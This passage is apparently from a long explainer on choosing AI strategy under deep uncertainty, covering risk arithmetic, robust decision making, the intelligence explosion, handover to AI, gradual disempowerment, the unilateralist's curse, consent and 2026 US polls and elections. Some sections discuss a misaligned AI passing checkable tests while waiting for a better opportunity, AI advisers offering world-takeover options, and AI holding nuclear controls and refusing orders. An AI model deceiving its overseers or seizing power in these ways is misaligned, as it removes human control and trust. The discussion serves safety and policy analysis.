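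Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, even though this seems to be a strong argument for working on Plan A. The same arithmetic can explain why. Suppose Plan A has a 5% chance of happening. Research that eliminated its 7% risk would lower the overall risk by only 0.35 percentage points. If Plan D has a 40% chance, research that cut its risk by 5 points would lower the overall risk by 2 points. Work on a likely plan is therefore best aimed at making it safer, while for an unlikely plan it is better to raise the chance that it happens.

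The overall level of risk matters less here than the difference between the plans. Someone who put the risk at 90% under Plan E and 88% under Plan A would be far more pessimistic than Greenblatt, but would expect the same 10-point shift to cut the risk by only 0.2 points. Someone who thought all of Greenblatt's figures were ten times too high would expect a cut of 0.68 points, so the optimist has more reason than the pessimist to campaign for Plan A. A government therefore most needs to know how much each policy would change the probability of doom, which surveys of the overall probability don't measure. Sarma and colleagues make a similar complaint, and want forecasters to say how their estimates would change under different decisions.

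### Looking for the strategy that fails least

Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. Planners who face it in climate policy and disaster protection often use a method called robust decision making. They test each option in many possible futures without first agreeing on a forecast, note where it fails, and change it to fail less often.

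The next table is a small example with invented numbers. It gives each strategy's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe in each of four futures. A strategy passes if that chance is at least 60%.

| Future | National race | Joint slowdown | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy and agreements hold | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Alignment is easy and agreements break down | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| Alignment is hard and agreements hold | 15% | 65% | 85% |
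| Alignment is hard and agreements break down | 15% | 25% | 30% |

Each strategy passes in two futures, so counting passes doesn't show which strategy is best. The race fails whenever alignment is hard, while the slowdown and the halt fail whenever agreements break down. Suppose faster inspections would limit the damage from a breakdown and add 15 points to both of those strategies in the second and fourth futures. Each would then pass in three of the four futures, so inspections would be worth developing before anyone had decided between a slowdown and a halt.

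Counting futures can bring probabilities back in unnoticed, because it treats every future as equally important. A planner who listed ten more futures in which alignment was easy would make the race look better. The result also depends on the pass mark. At 80%, the halt passes in two of the original futures and the others pass in only one. Somebody also has to estimate the numbers in the table. A flood planner can use a model of the river that engineers have checked against real floods, but nobody has a comparable model of superintelligence.

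Ziosi and colleagues conclude that the method's suitability for the most advanced AI is largely untested. They also criticize ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which works poorly when uncertainty is high or harms are hard to measure. There is no relevant historical data on loss of control to use in either method.

Sarma and colleagues apply the idea without the modelling, by looking for actions that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Their list for governments includes technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for talking to other countries. Other policies make sense mainly on one timeline, such as immediate strict safety rules if transformative AI is close, or waiting to see how AI affects jobs if it is further off.

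They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their approach, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They advise against making the response automatic, because people may dispute what any threshold means when the time comes. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, without much change in policy.

These recommendations are sensible but limited. Each is easy to support because it is compatible with a halt, a slowdown or a race, but none stops a dangerous project. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right. They also give the case against assuming the worst, which is that a government that points to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any expense, and badly designed rules could protect large companies from competition.

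A more modest aid is to make leaders write down what they don't know. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever approves an AI system should explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if parts of it were wrong, and list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The method worked in a written exercise on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, but no real decision-maker has yet been tested this way.

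### Could one missed argument reverse the answer?

In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Nick Bostrom described a deeper problem. Someone may reason carefully from everything they know and still work hard in the wrong direction because they have missed a crucial consideration, an idea or argument that would overturn their conclusion rather than just adjust it.

In the debate over whether Plan A should add chips or improve algorithms, successive arguments have favoured opposite sides. Easier supervision favours chips, Tom Davidson's objection about a more explosive breakdown favours algorithms, and the risk of leaks to secret projects favours chips again. Further arguments could change the answer again.

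Suppose a plan looks good today, and each further consideration has a 20% chance of reversing that judgment. After one, there is an 80% chance that the plan still looks good. After two, the chance is 68%, which is the 64% chance that neither reverses the judgment plus the 4% chance that both do. After five, it is only 54%, little better than a coin toss. If each consideration had a 5% chance of reversing the judgment, the plan would have about an 80% chance of still looking good after five.

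One reply is that important arguments tend to emerge early, so later ones should reverse the conclusion less often. That is plausible for a mature subject, but less so for this one, where Davidson's objection appeared only after the AI Futures Project had spent a long time refining its plan. Bostrom advised spending more on analysis, avoiding drastic action based on a recent idea, and looking for things that seem good from many points of view, such as peace and international cooperation. A 54% chance of being right is still worth acting on if being wrong would do no more harm than being right would do good, but that may not be true of an irreversible launch.

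The philosopher Hilary Greaves raised a related doubt in *Cluelessness* (2016). Every action has unforeseeable consequences that continue for centuries and may be far larger than the ones people can foresee. Catching a later bus can change whom a person meets, which children are born and everything those children do. Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance is harmless because we have no more reason to expect good distant effects from the later bus than from the earlier one, so the possibilities cancel out.

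Uncertain long-term effects do not cancel out when there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad ones and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that prevents deaths from malaria. Saving lives may affect population growth, which may help or harm later generations in many ways. A halt to AI development is at least as hard to assess. It might give humanity time to mature before building superintelligence, or it might create a surveillance system that outlasts the danger. If the chance that a halt improves the distant future could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, its unknown long-term effects could outweigh every benefit that people can predict.

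Some philosophers reply that a person should settle on a best guess, perhaps 52%, and act on it. Critics find this arbitrary, since an equally careful person might say 48% and do the opposite. Longtermists often answer that a few outcomes have unusually predictable long-run effects. The effects of most actions soon become impossible to trace, but if humanity dies out, it will stay extinct. This helps people decide whether to reduce the risk of extinction, at least if they expect the future to be good on balance. It helps less with choosing a strategy, because advocates of a halt and advocates of a race both claim their approach would reduce that risk.

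Another reply is to give the distant effects less weight, or none, and judge the strategies by their effects on people over the next few decades. Preventing a catastrophe that could kill everyone alive would still be extremely important. But the experts disagree about the next few decades as well. And the distant effects of letting companies carry on are just as hard to foresee as those of stopping them, so cluelessness doesn't favour leaving things as they are.

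## Can the hardest choices be postponed or handed to AI?

If nobody can tell which strategy is best, one response is to leave the decisions that can wait to people who know more, or to AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) agree that some decisions should wait. But they argue that AI could force the world to make many others within a few years, some of them before any AI is good enough to help.

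### A century of change in ten years

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the cost of running an AI of a given ability was falling tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the research AI can do by 25 each year (10 × 2.5). If AI did as much research in one year as all human scientists combined, it would do 25 times as much the next.

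Technology would advance less than 25 times as fast, because many experiments take time however many researchers plan them. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, and fields such as drug development less. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. That needs an average speed-up of only about ten times, so their forecast could hold even if they have overestimated some of the growth. It would fail if AI never matched human researchers, or if slow experiments held back most fields. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would add that inventions change little until people use them, which can take decades.

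To show what such a pace would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have lasted about 31 hours. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks."

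The danger of faster technological change comes from the things that don't speed up with it, such as human thinking. If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast people think, history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Institutions have fixed schedules as well. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its main meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly in part because the agency must give 15 days' public notice. If technology advanced ten times faster, a month's delay would cover as much change as ten months do now. AI could prepare the documents in minutes, but officials would still have to read them, argue about them and agree.

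### Which decisions can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, on the grounds that an aligned superintelligence would solve the rest. To decide whether a problem can wait, they ask roughly three questions:

1. Will the problem arrive before AI that can help with it?
2. Will the chance to act disappear before then?
3. Could work done now bring good AI advice sooner, or get it to more of the people who need it?

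If the answer to all three is no, the problem can wait. For example, if AI will soon make it much faster to find new drugs, extra searching by hand today will achieve little. The table applies these questions to the main decisions they expect.

| Decision | Why it could be hard to reverse | Can it wait for better AI advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the most capable AI | A group that seized power could use AI to keep it | No, because that group might also control the AI whose help everyone else needed |
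| How to defend against new weapons, such as engineered diseases and drone swarms | An attack could kill a large share of humanity | No, because the weapons may come first |
| How to keep public debate honest when AI can argue for anything | False beliefs could spread and protect themselves from correction | No, because persuasive AI may arrive before AI that can help govern it |
| How to share AI's benefits | The winner of a race has little reason to share afterwards | No, because rivals are most likely to agree before they know who will win |
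| What rights digital minds should have | Early laws could set lasting precedents | Only partly |
| Who may claim resources in space | The first to arrive could keep them indefinitely | Settlement can wait, but an agreement to delay it can't |
| How to govern nanotechnology | Little reason to expect it early | Mostly yes |

The row on sharing benefits rests on a comparison between a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources and a 20% chance of having all of them. A country's average share is the same either way, but most governments would prefer the guarantee, since the first fifth is worth far more to them than the last.

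Some chances to act may close soon through ordinary lawmaking and diplomacy. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the terms of a new one could still apply after an intelligence explosion.

To use these questions, a government must forecast the order in which technologies will arrive, and its forecast could easily be wrong. If it prepares for a problem that AI later solves, it wastes some effort, but if it relies on AI to solve a problem and the AI arrives too late, it may never get another chance. This favours cheap preparations, such as training a few specialists in nanotechnology, even for problems that can probably wait.

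MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider ways to gain more time. A leading country could slow down when AI progress is fastest, as Dario Amodei hopes the United States will. They also suggest that companies could start the intelligence explosion earlier by improving algorithms now. That would leave fewer improvements to find later, so progress might be less rapid at its peak and people would have longer to use good AI advice. But the dangerous period would start sooner, when alignment research was less advanced.

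### Reaching safety before choosing a future

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes postponing humanity's largest choices. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level and keep it there. People would then work out what kind of future they wanted, during a "long reflection", before committing to building it. Nobody would have to decide in the next few years whether to settle other galaxies or replace human bodies with digital ones.

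According to the research group Convergence Analysis, the safe condition would require the existential risk from AI to be negligible and stay so for a very long time. People would also have to keep their options open, so that they don't become stuck in a future that is safe but bad or mediocre. Nuclear deterrence would not qualify, because it works only as long as leaders behave rationally.

The risk has to be so low because small yearly risks add up. Convergence Analysis asks for a condition that would last several hundred or several thousand years on average before it failed. If the average is 500 years, the yearly risk is 0.2%, and the chance of getting through a 50-year reflection is about 90%, but the chance of getting through a 500-year reflection is only 37% (0.998⁵⁰⁰). Raising that 37% to 95% would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%, or an average of nearly 10,000 years before failure.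 A short reflection is much easier to protect, though people might not finish reflecting in that time.

Safety and openness can also pull apart. A world stays safe only if something stops people from building dangerous AI, and anything strong enough to do that for centuries may also be strong enough to stop them from changing the rules. Convergence Analysis describes three possible end states, and each has trouble with one requirement or the other:

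- A lasting moratorium keeps superintelligence available as a later choice, but needs rival governments to cooperate for generations.
- An "AI Leviathan", a single AI or AI-equipped agency with the power to enforce safety, could be very stable, but a mistake in its design might be permanent.
- Defensive acceleration leaves power spread out, but the world is safe only while defences stay ahead of attacks, which nobody can guarantee.

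The same conflict arose after Hiroshima. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs, and thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly to force other countries to accept it, if necessary by war. Russell counted it as an advantage that nobody could resist this authority, but anyone who wanted to keep humanity's options open would have seen that as the main objection. Albert Einstein rejected preventive war, warning that even a victorious West would spend generations policing the Soviet Union.

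A partial answer is to restrict only the few actions that would end everyone else's choices. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree, at least for a time, not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System. This would protect many other options, since whoever reached other stars first might hold them indefinitely. But someone would still have to enforce the agreement, and the temptation to break it would be great. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that launching a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's energy output.

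Safety alone would not ensure that people reflect well. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI could help harmful ideologies spread, and that people might protect themselves by refusing to hear any new arguments, including correct ones. A long reflection would need institutions that help people change their minds, as well as protection from disaster.

### How good is AI advice?

Better advice could relieve some of the time pressure. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could come to forecast events better than the best human forecasters, and help governments predict a policy's effects before adopting it. It might also help people give up false beliefs. In an experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

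Forecasters can build a track record only on questions whose answers become known fairly soon. An AI with a good record might help a president judge whether a rival will accept inspections by the spring. That record would be much weaker evidence that the AI can judge whether a halt would leave humanity better off in 2100, because nobody has been able to score forecasts like that.

Open-ended research is a harder test, because part of the work is deciding what to ask and which results matter. An AI might reuse existing ideas, rely on its first attempt or miss the key finding, and still write a convincing report. Language models also tend to favour their own output, which is a serious problem when an AI adviser is comparing its own plan with someone else's.

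AI has solved famous mathematical problems, but a computer can check a proof line by line, and strategic arguments can't be checked that way. The arguments that reversed earlier conclusions about Plan A, such as Tom Davidson's about spare chips, came from noticing questions that others had missed. Success at mathematics is weak evidence that an AI adviser could notice such questions without being asked.

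Even when a leader makes the final choice, an AI adviser also has influence because it selects the options to present. The AI Futures Project expects that if one company aligned superintelligence first, the AIs would offer its leaders several options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. Because of this influence, MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies to settle in advance whether an AI adviser should flatter politicians, challenge their views or refuse to help them grab power. They add that officials already choose many human advisers for loyalty, so leaders might ignore even excellent AI advice that they disliked.

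### Who checks the adviser?

The circularity is worst when leaders ask AI whether they can trust AI. An aligned system and a misaligned, power-seeking one would both answer that they were safe to rely on, so the answer isn't evidence either way. Leaders need some reason to trust the system before they can rely on its advice about trust.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI could earn trust by answering hard questions whose answers people can later check, and that this trust might extend to questions whose answers they can't check. A good record shows competence, but it is weaker evidence of honesty, because a misaligned AI waiting for a better opportunity would also answer the checkable questions correctly.

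Asking several AIs may help less than it seems to, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. If each of three AIs had a 10% chance of recommending the same disastrous plan, all three would recommend it 0.1% of the time if their faults were independent, but 10% of the time if they shared the same fault.

A safer approach is to use AI's work without trusting the AI. People can accept a computer-checked proof whatever the motives of the system that wrote it. If an AI found a flaw in an inspection scheme, engineers could confirm it by experiment. Plan A starts with this approach. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, contained and possibly misaligned AIs would first help researchers produce AIs that do honest alignment work instead of faking it. Those AIs could then take on problems whose solutions are harder for people to check. The sequence works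 only if people can verify the early steps themselves.

### Giving AI the final say

*AI 2040* ends with governments giving AIs power as well as taking their advice. Around 2040, when researchers are very certain that their AIs are fully aligned, those AIs receive what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state, which includes control of nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. But if either attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

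By that stage, the plan's writers expect the remaining dangers to come mainly from people, who might break the deal or start a war. With AI holding the final controls, the world could be patient again. The story moves on to superintelligence soon after the handover, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should let them take that long.

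The division between the two layers is hard to draw. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president, who then gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Someone has to decide beforehand how sure the AI must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If the president can overrule the AI, it may not stop a coup. If nobody can overrule it, a mistaken refusal during a real attack would stand, as would any other mistake in how the AI understood its duties.

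Technical alignment would not be enough to resolve such cases, because the AIs would also need good judgement about ethics and politics. After superintelligence, the plan relies on them for still harder questions. For example, its rules for settling space forbid torture and slavery, and applying those rules to digital minds would require working out which minds can suffer and what counts as consent. Critics doubt that AI will become philosophically competent simply by becoming more capable. Developers can train an AI on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but philosophers don't agree on which answers in ethics are correct. A member of the AI Futures Project team has agreed with the critics that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The team hopes that years of work with AI at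 roughly human level would give people time to make progress.

The wider idea of letting AI direct humanity's future is called "handoverism", and it has many critics. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks what democracy would mean in such a world and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing reasonably suggests otherwise, as do more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

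Rejecting handover is easier than describing an alternative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds every proposed alternative either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that people could stay in control by using well-monitored, aligned AIs to keep more dangerous ones from becoming able to threaten the world. But Barak expects this to fail on the current course, and according to Mowshowitz it would require a limit on the speed of AI progress that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Anyone who wants both superintelligence and lasting human control therefore still needs a plan for achieving both.

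### Losing control without deciding to

Plan A's handover would at least be a public decision that people could debate and refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without ever making such a decision, a process often called gradual disempowerment. As MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the argument, AI systems become better than people at running companies, governments and cultural life, and people hand over one task after another because each change seems to help. Together, these changes leave human wishes with less and less influence over what happens.

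Each year, a ministry might let AI take over a tenth of the decisions its staff still make. After ten years, staff would still make about 35% of the original decisions, and after twenty years about 12% (0.9²⁰). No year's change would be larger than the first, which looked harmless. By then, the staff who understood the work might have retired, and the remaining officials might approve recommendations they could no longer judge.

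Competition makes it hard to stop handing control to AI. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its neighbours. Even an owner who dislikes the trend has a reason to join it. Alignment doesn't prevent this, because every AI could be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Private choices could add up in the same way. One critic of *AI 2040* imagines a religious believer telling an AI assistant to keep them faithful for life. Others copy the request to prove their own devotion, until a whole community has closed itself to new ideas without anyone planning it. Members might find it very hard to be the first to withdraw the instruction.

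Delegation doesn't always mean losing control. Mowshowitz points out that people already let AI make some decisions whenever they have it write code, and they can take the task back if they dislike the result. The difficulty is noticing when they no longer can. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Sarma and colleagues, want people to agree on a warning sign in advance, so that a series of modest advances doesn't pass without a response. Governments could set similar limits on delegation, for instance by requiring a ministry to show every year that its staff can still run essential services without AI. A company that did this voluntarily would pay to maintain skills that its competitors had let lapse, so the limits would probably have to bind everyone.

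## Who should decide?

If people keep the decision about superintelligence instead of handing it to AI, they still have to settle which people should make it. At present, a company or government able to launch a superintelligence might do so without asking anyone else. Whoever was most confident that it was safe would then make the choice.

### The most optimistic decides for everyone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all, even if the others disagree. Suppose ten well-meaning developers independently assess a system that it would be a mistake to launch, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is about 60% (0.95¹⁰), so the chance that at least one launches it is about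 40%.

If N actors each have an independent probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 5%, that chance is 64% for twenty developers. Ten developers would each have to reduce their own chance of error to about 0.5% to bring the combined chance down to 5%.

Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. The average of the ten assessments might be quite accurate, but the launch depends on the most favourable one, which tends to be further above the truth in larger groups. Auctions have a similar problem, since the highest bidder has often overestimated what the prize is worth. In a real race, profit and fear of rivals would make mistaken launches even more likely.

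The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists may well have made the same discovery and kept quiet, but their silence achieved little once Rotblat had spoken.

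### When should the optimist defer?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies, one of which is for the actors to share their evidence and try to agree. If they can't, each can discount its own judgement, because its decision matters only if everyone else has decided against acting. In one version of their model, a lone actor should go ahead whenever it estimates the value of acting at more than zero. With four actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above about 1, which is as large as the typical error.

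The remaining remedy is for actors to defer to the group even if they disagree with it. They could follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until they agreed on guidelines at a conference in February 1975.

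A vote requires deciding who can vote. If only actors able to launch a project can vote, the result may favour launching, because those who thought it too dangerous never built the means. This applies closely to AI, since someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone is unlikely to found a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, and excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result.

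Deference can also prevent good actions. If a useful treaty needs ten countries to ratify it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. A single veto sometimes blocks useful action at the UN Security Council, and could do so under the draft halt treaty, which lets the United States and China each block a surprise inspection.

People who defied their colleagues have also done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends such independence and notes that people often invoke the curse to stop someone else from acting. But Bostrom and colleagues argue that history may remember the times defiance succeeded better than the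 times it failed. They also accept that where people are already too obedient, more deference would make things worse.

The case for deference is much stronger for a launch than for a warning, because a mistaken launch might leave nobody to correct it. If an employee warns of a safety problem and is wrong, the company can usually answer the charge and recover.

### Same odds, different interests

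People with the same evidence and the same estimate of the risk could still want different launch dates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Suppose everyone agrees that launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that ten years of research would reduce this to 5%. If it is launched today, each person has an 80% chance of being alive after the launch. Waiting ten years raises that chance to 94% (0.99 × 0.95) for a 20-year-old with a 99% chance of living that long, but lowers it to 38% (0.40 × 0.95) for an 80-year-old with a 40% chance of living that long. If each wants the best chance of survival, the 20-year-old will prefer to wait and the 80-year-old will prefer to launch today. Neither is mistaken, and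 further research on AI safety would not make them agree.

Poor people have a strong reason to want superintelligence soon if it would bring medicine and comfort to everyone, but little reason if it would enrich only its owners. Bostrom notes that the country that leads AI development might gain more than others, but leaves that possibility out of his analysis.

Some moral theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, which would generally favour an earlier launch. But the effect depends on who counts as worst-off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get more weight and the best launch date is earlier. But if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, the young are worse off because they might never reach that age, and the best date is later.

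Bostrom rejects the idea of a complete life, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Many old people therefore value extra time highly even now, though the study didn't test whether they would risk everyone else's lives to get it.

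### Can anyone consent on behalf of everyone?

Many critics of AI companies start from a different principle, that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on everyone without their consent. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, complains that companies are pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent".

One objection is that people routinely impose small risks on strangers without asking permission, as drivers do on pedestrians. Road crashes kill roughly 1 in 7,000 people a year worldwide, but a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone would expose each person to nearly 700 times that risk at once. Governments also set traffic rules and require drivers to pass a test, and no equivalent exists for launching a superintelligence.

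A harder objection is that delay also leads to deaths. People who die of cancer during a halt didn't consent to the halt either. Defenders of consent can answer that killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure in time. A dying patient may have a right to try an experimental drug, but not to give it to the whole town. This answer may not convince the patient, and it won't convince people who judge policies only by how many lives they save.

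Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, as Haggstrom accepts. Even if each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refused would be over 99.9%. A vote is more workable, but the people who voted yes would be giving permission on behalf of those who voted no. A vote would also normally leave out children, who make up nearly 30% of the world's population and have some of the strongest reasons to wait.

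### What does the public want?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The institute's website lists 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and right. But people chose whether to sign, so the number is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

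Polls are better evidence, though the answers depend on the choices offered. The institute published a survey at around the same time, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Its main results appear in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). Two polls with more questions followed in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the one by AP-NORC, a research centre run with the Associated Press. The other, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers trust and regulation as well as speed.

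| Poll | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025, margin of error 2.2 points | What should happen with advanced AI | 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | Whether AI in the United States is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about a quarter the right pace |
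| Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options comes closest to what American AI companies should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | The same | Whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The 64% who wanted to wait for proof of safety in 2025 may not amount to a majority for a halt, since only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate option. The two questions also covered different technology, since "powerful" AI could include systems well short of superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Just before the November elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens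 Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Support for caution crosses party lines. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac found, however, that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own.

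People are much less sure whom to trust with the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than chose either one. Fox News reported that its own poll showed voters want to go slow on AI but don't know who should guide its development.

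None of the questions in the table is about how much risk people would accept in return for longer lives, which is the choice in Bostrom's models. The respondents were also all Americans, who make up about 4% of the people a launch would affect.

### What did the 2026 elections decide?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was unusually prominent. Hashim (2026) judges in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong AI legislation much more likely.

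In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which suggests AI played a larger role. But voters could name several factors, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more people cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The paper describes AI's effect on the congressional results as unclear.

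Both sides of the argument about AI regulation spent heavily through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but can't donate directly to candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favour safety rules or oppose the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Democrats did so well that year that many of those Republicans might have lost regardless of what voters thought about AI.

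Local votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because AI's infrastructure was on the ballot. Gage reports that 40 of 41 such measures, across ten states, went against the industry. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also finds that opposition to data centres helped shape important elections. But someone can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence, and no ballot offered a choice between a halt, a slowdown and a race.

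### Four possible deciders

Companies decide by default, and the main alternatives are national governments, an international body and citizens' assemblies. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations.

| Decider | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Best access to its own models | Profits, prestige and fear of competitors | Days | Mainly to owners and the courts |
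| National government | Depends partly on what companies reveal | Wants growth and an advantage over rivals | Days in an emergency, years for a law | To its own citizens, if elections are free |
| International body | Depends on members and inspectors | Members pursue national interests | Slow, unless it has emergency powers | Indirect, through member governments |
| Citizens' assembly | Little at first, and organisers choose the experts | Few members have a direct stake in AI companies | Months | Weak, because voters can't remove its members |

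**Companies** know most about their own systems, but they also try to influence the people who would regulate them. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's side of the industry, which favoured wider regulation, and OpenAI's side, which favoured more freedom to innovate, had fought over the same congressional primary in New York. By then, AI companies had spent millions of dollars across 35 elections and got very little in return, but they still have a conflict of interest.

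**National governments** have a better claim to act for the public, and they can move fast, as the American government did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. But governments also compete with each other. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown because it might help China, while 67% of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. National law also shifts the unilateralist's curse from developers to governments, because if every developer obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for everyone.

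**An international body** could prevent this, and only such a body could represent most of the people at risk. But powerful members will probably insist on vetoes, which would weaken it. The American–Chinese dialogue that began in November 2026 falls far short of such a body, because it commits the two countries only to talk and excludes all others.

**Citizens' assemblies** are best suited to questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of cures. Ireland's 99-member assembly began discussing the country's abortion ban in late 2016, and the country voted to lift the ban in a referendum about a year and a half later. A process that long would be quick for a treaty but could be too slow during an intelligence explosion.

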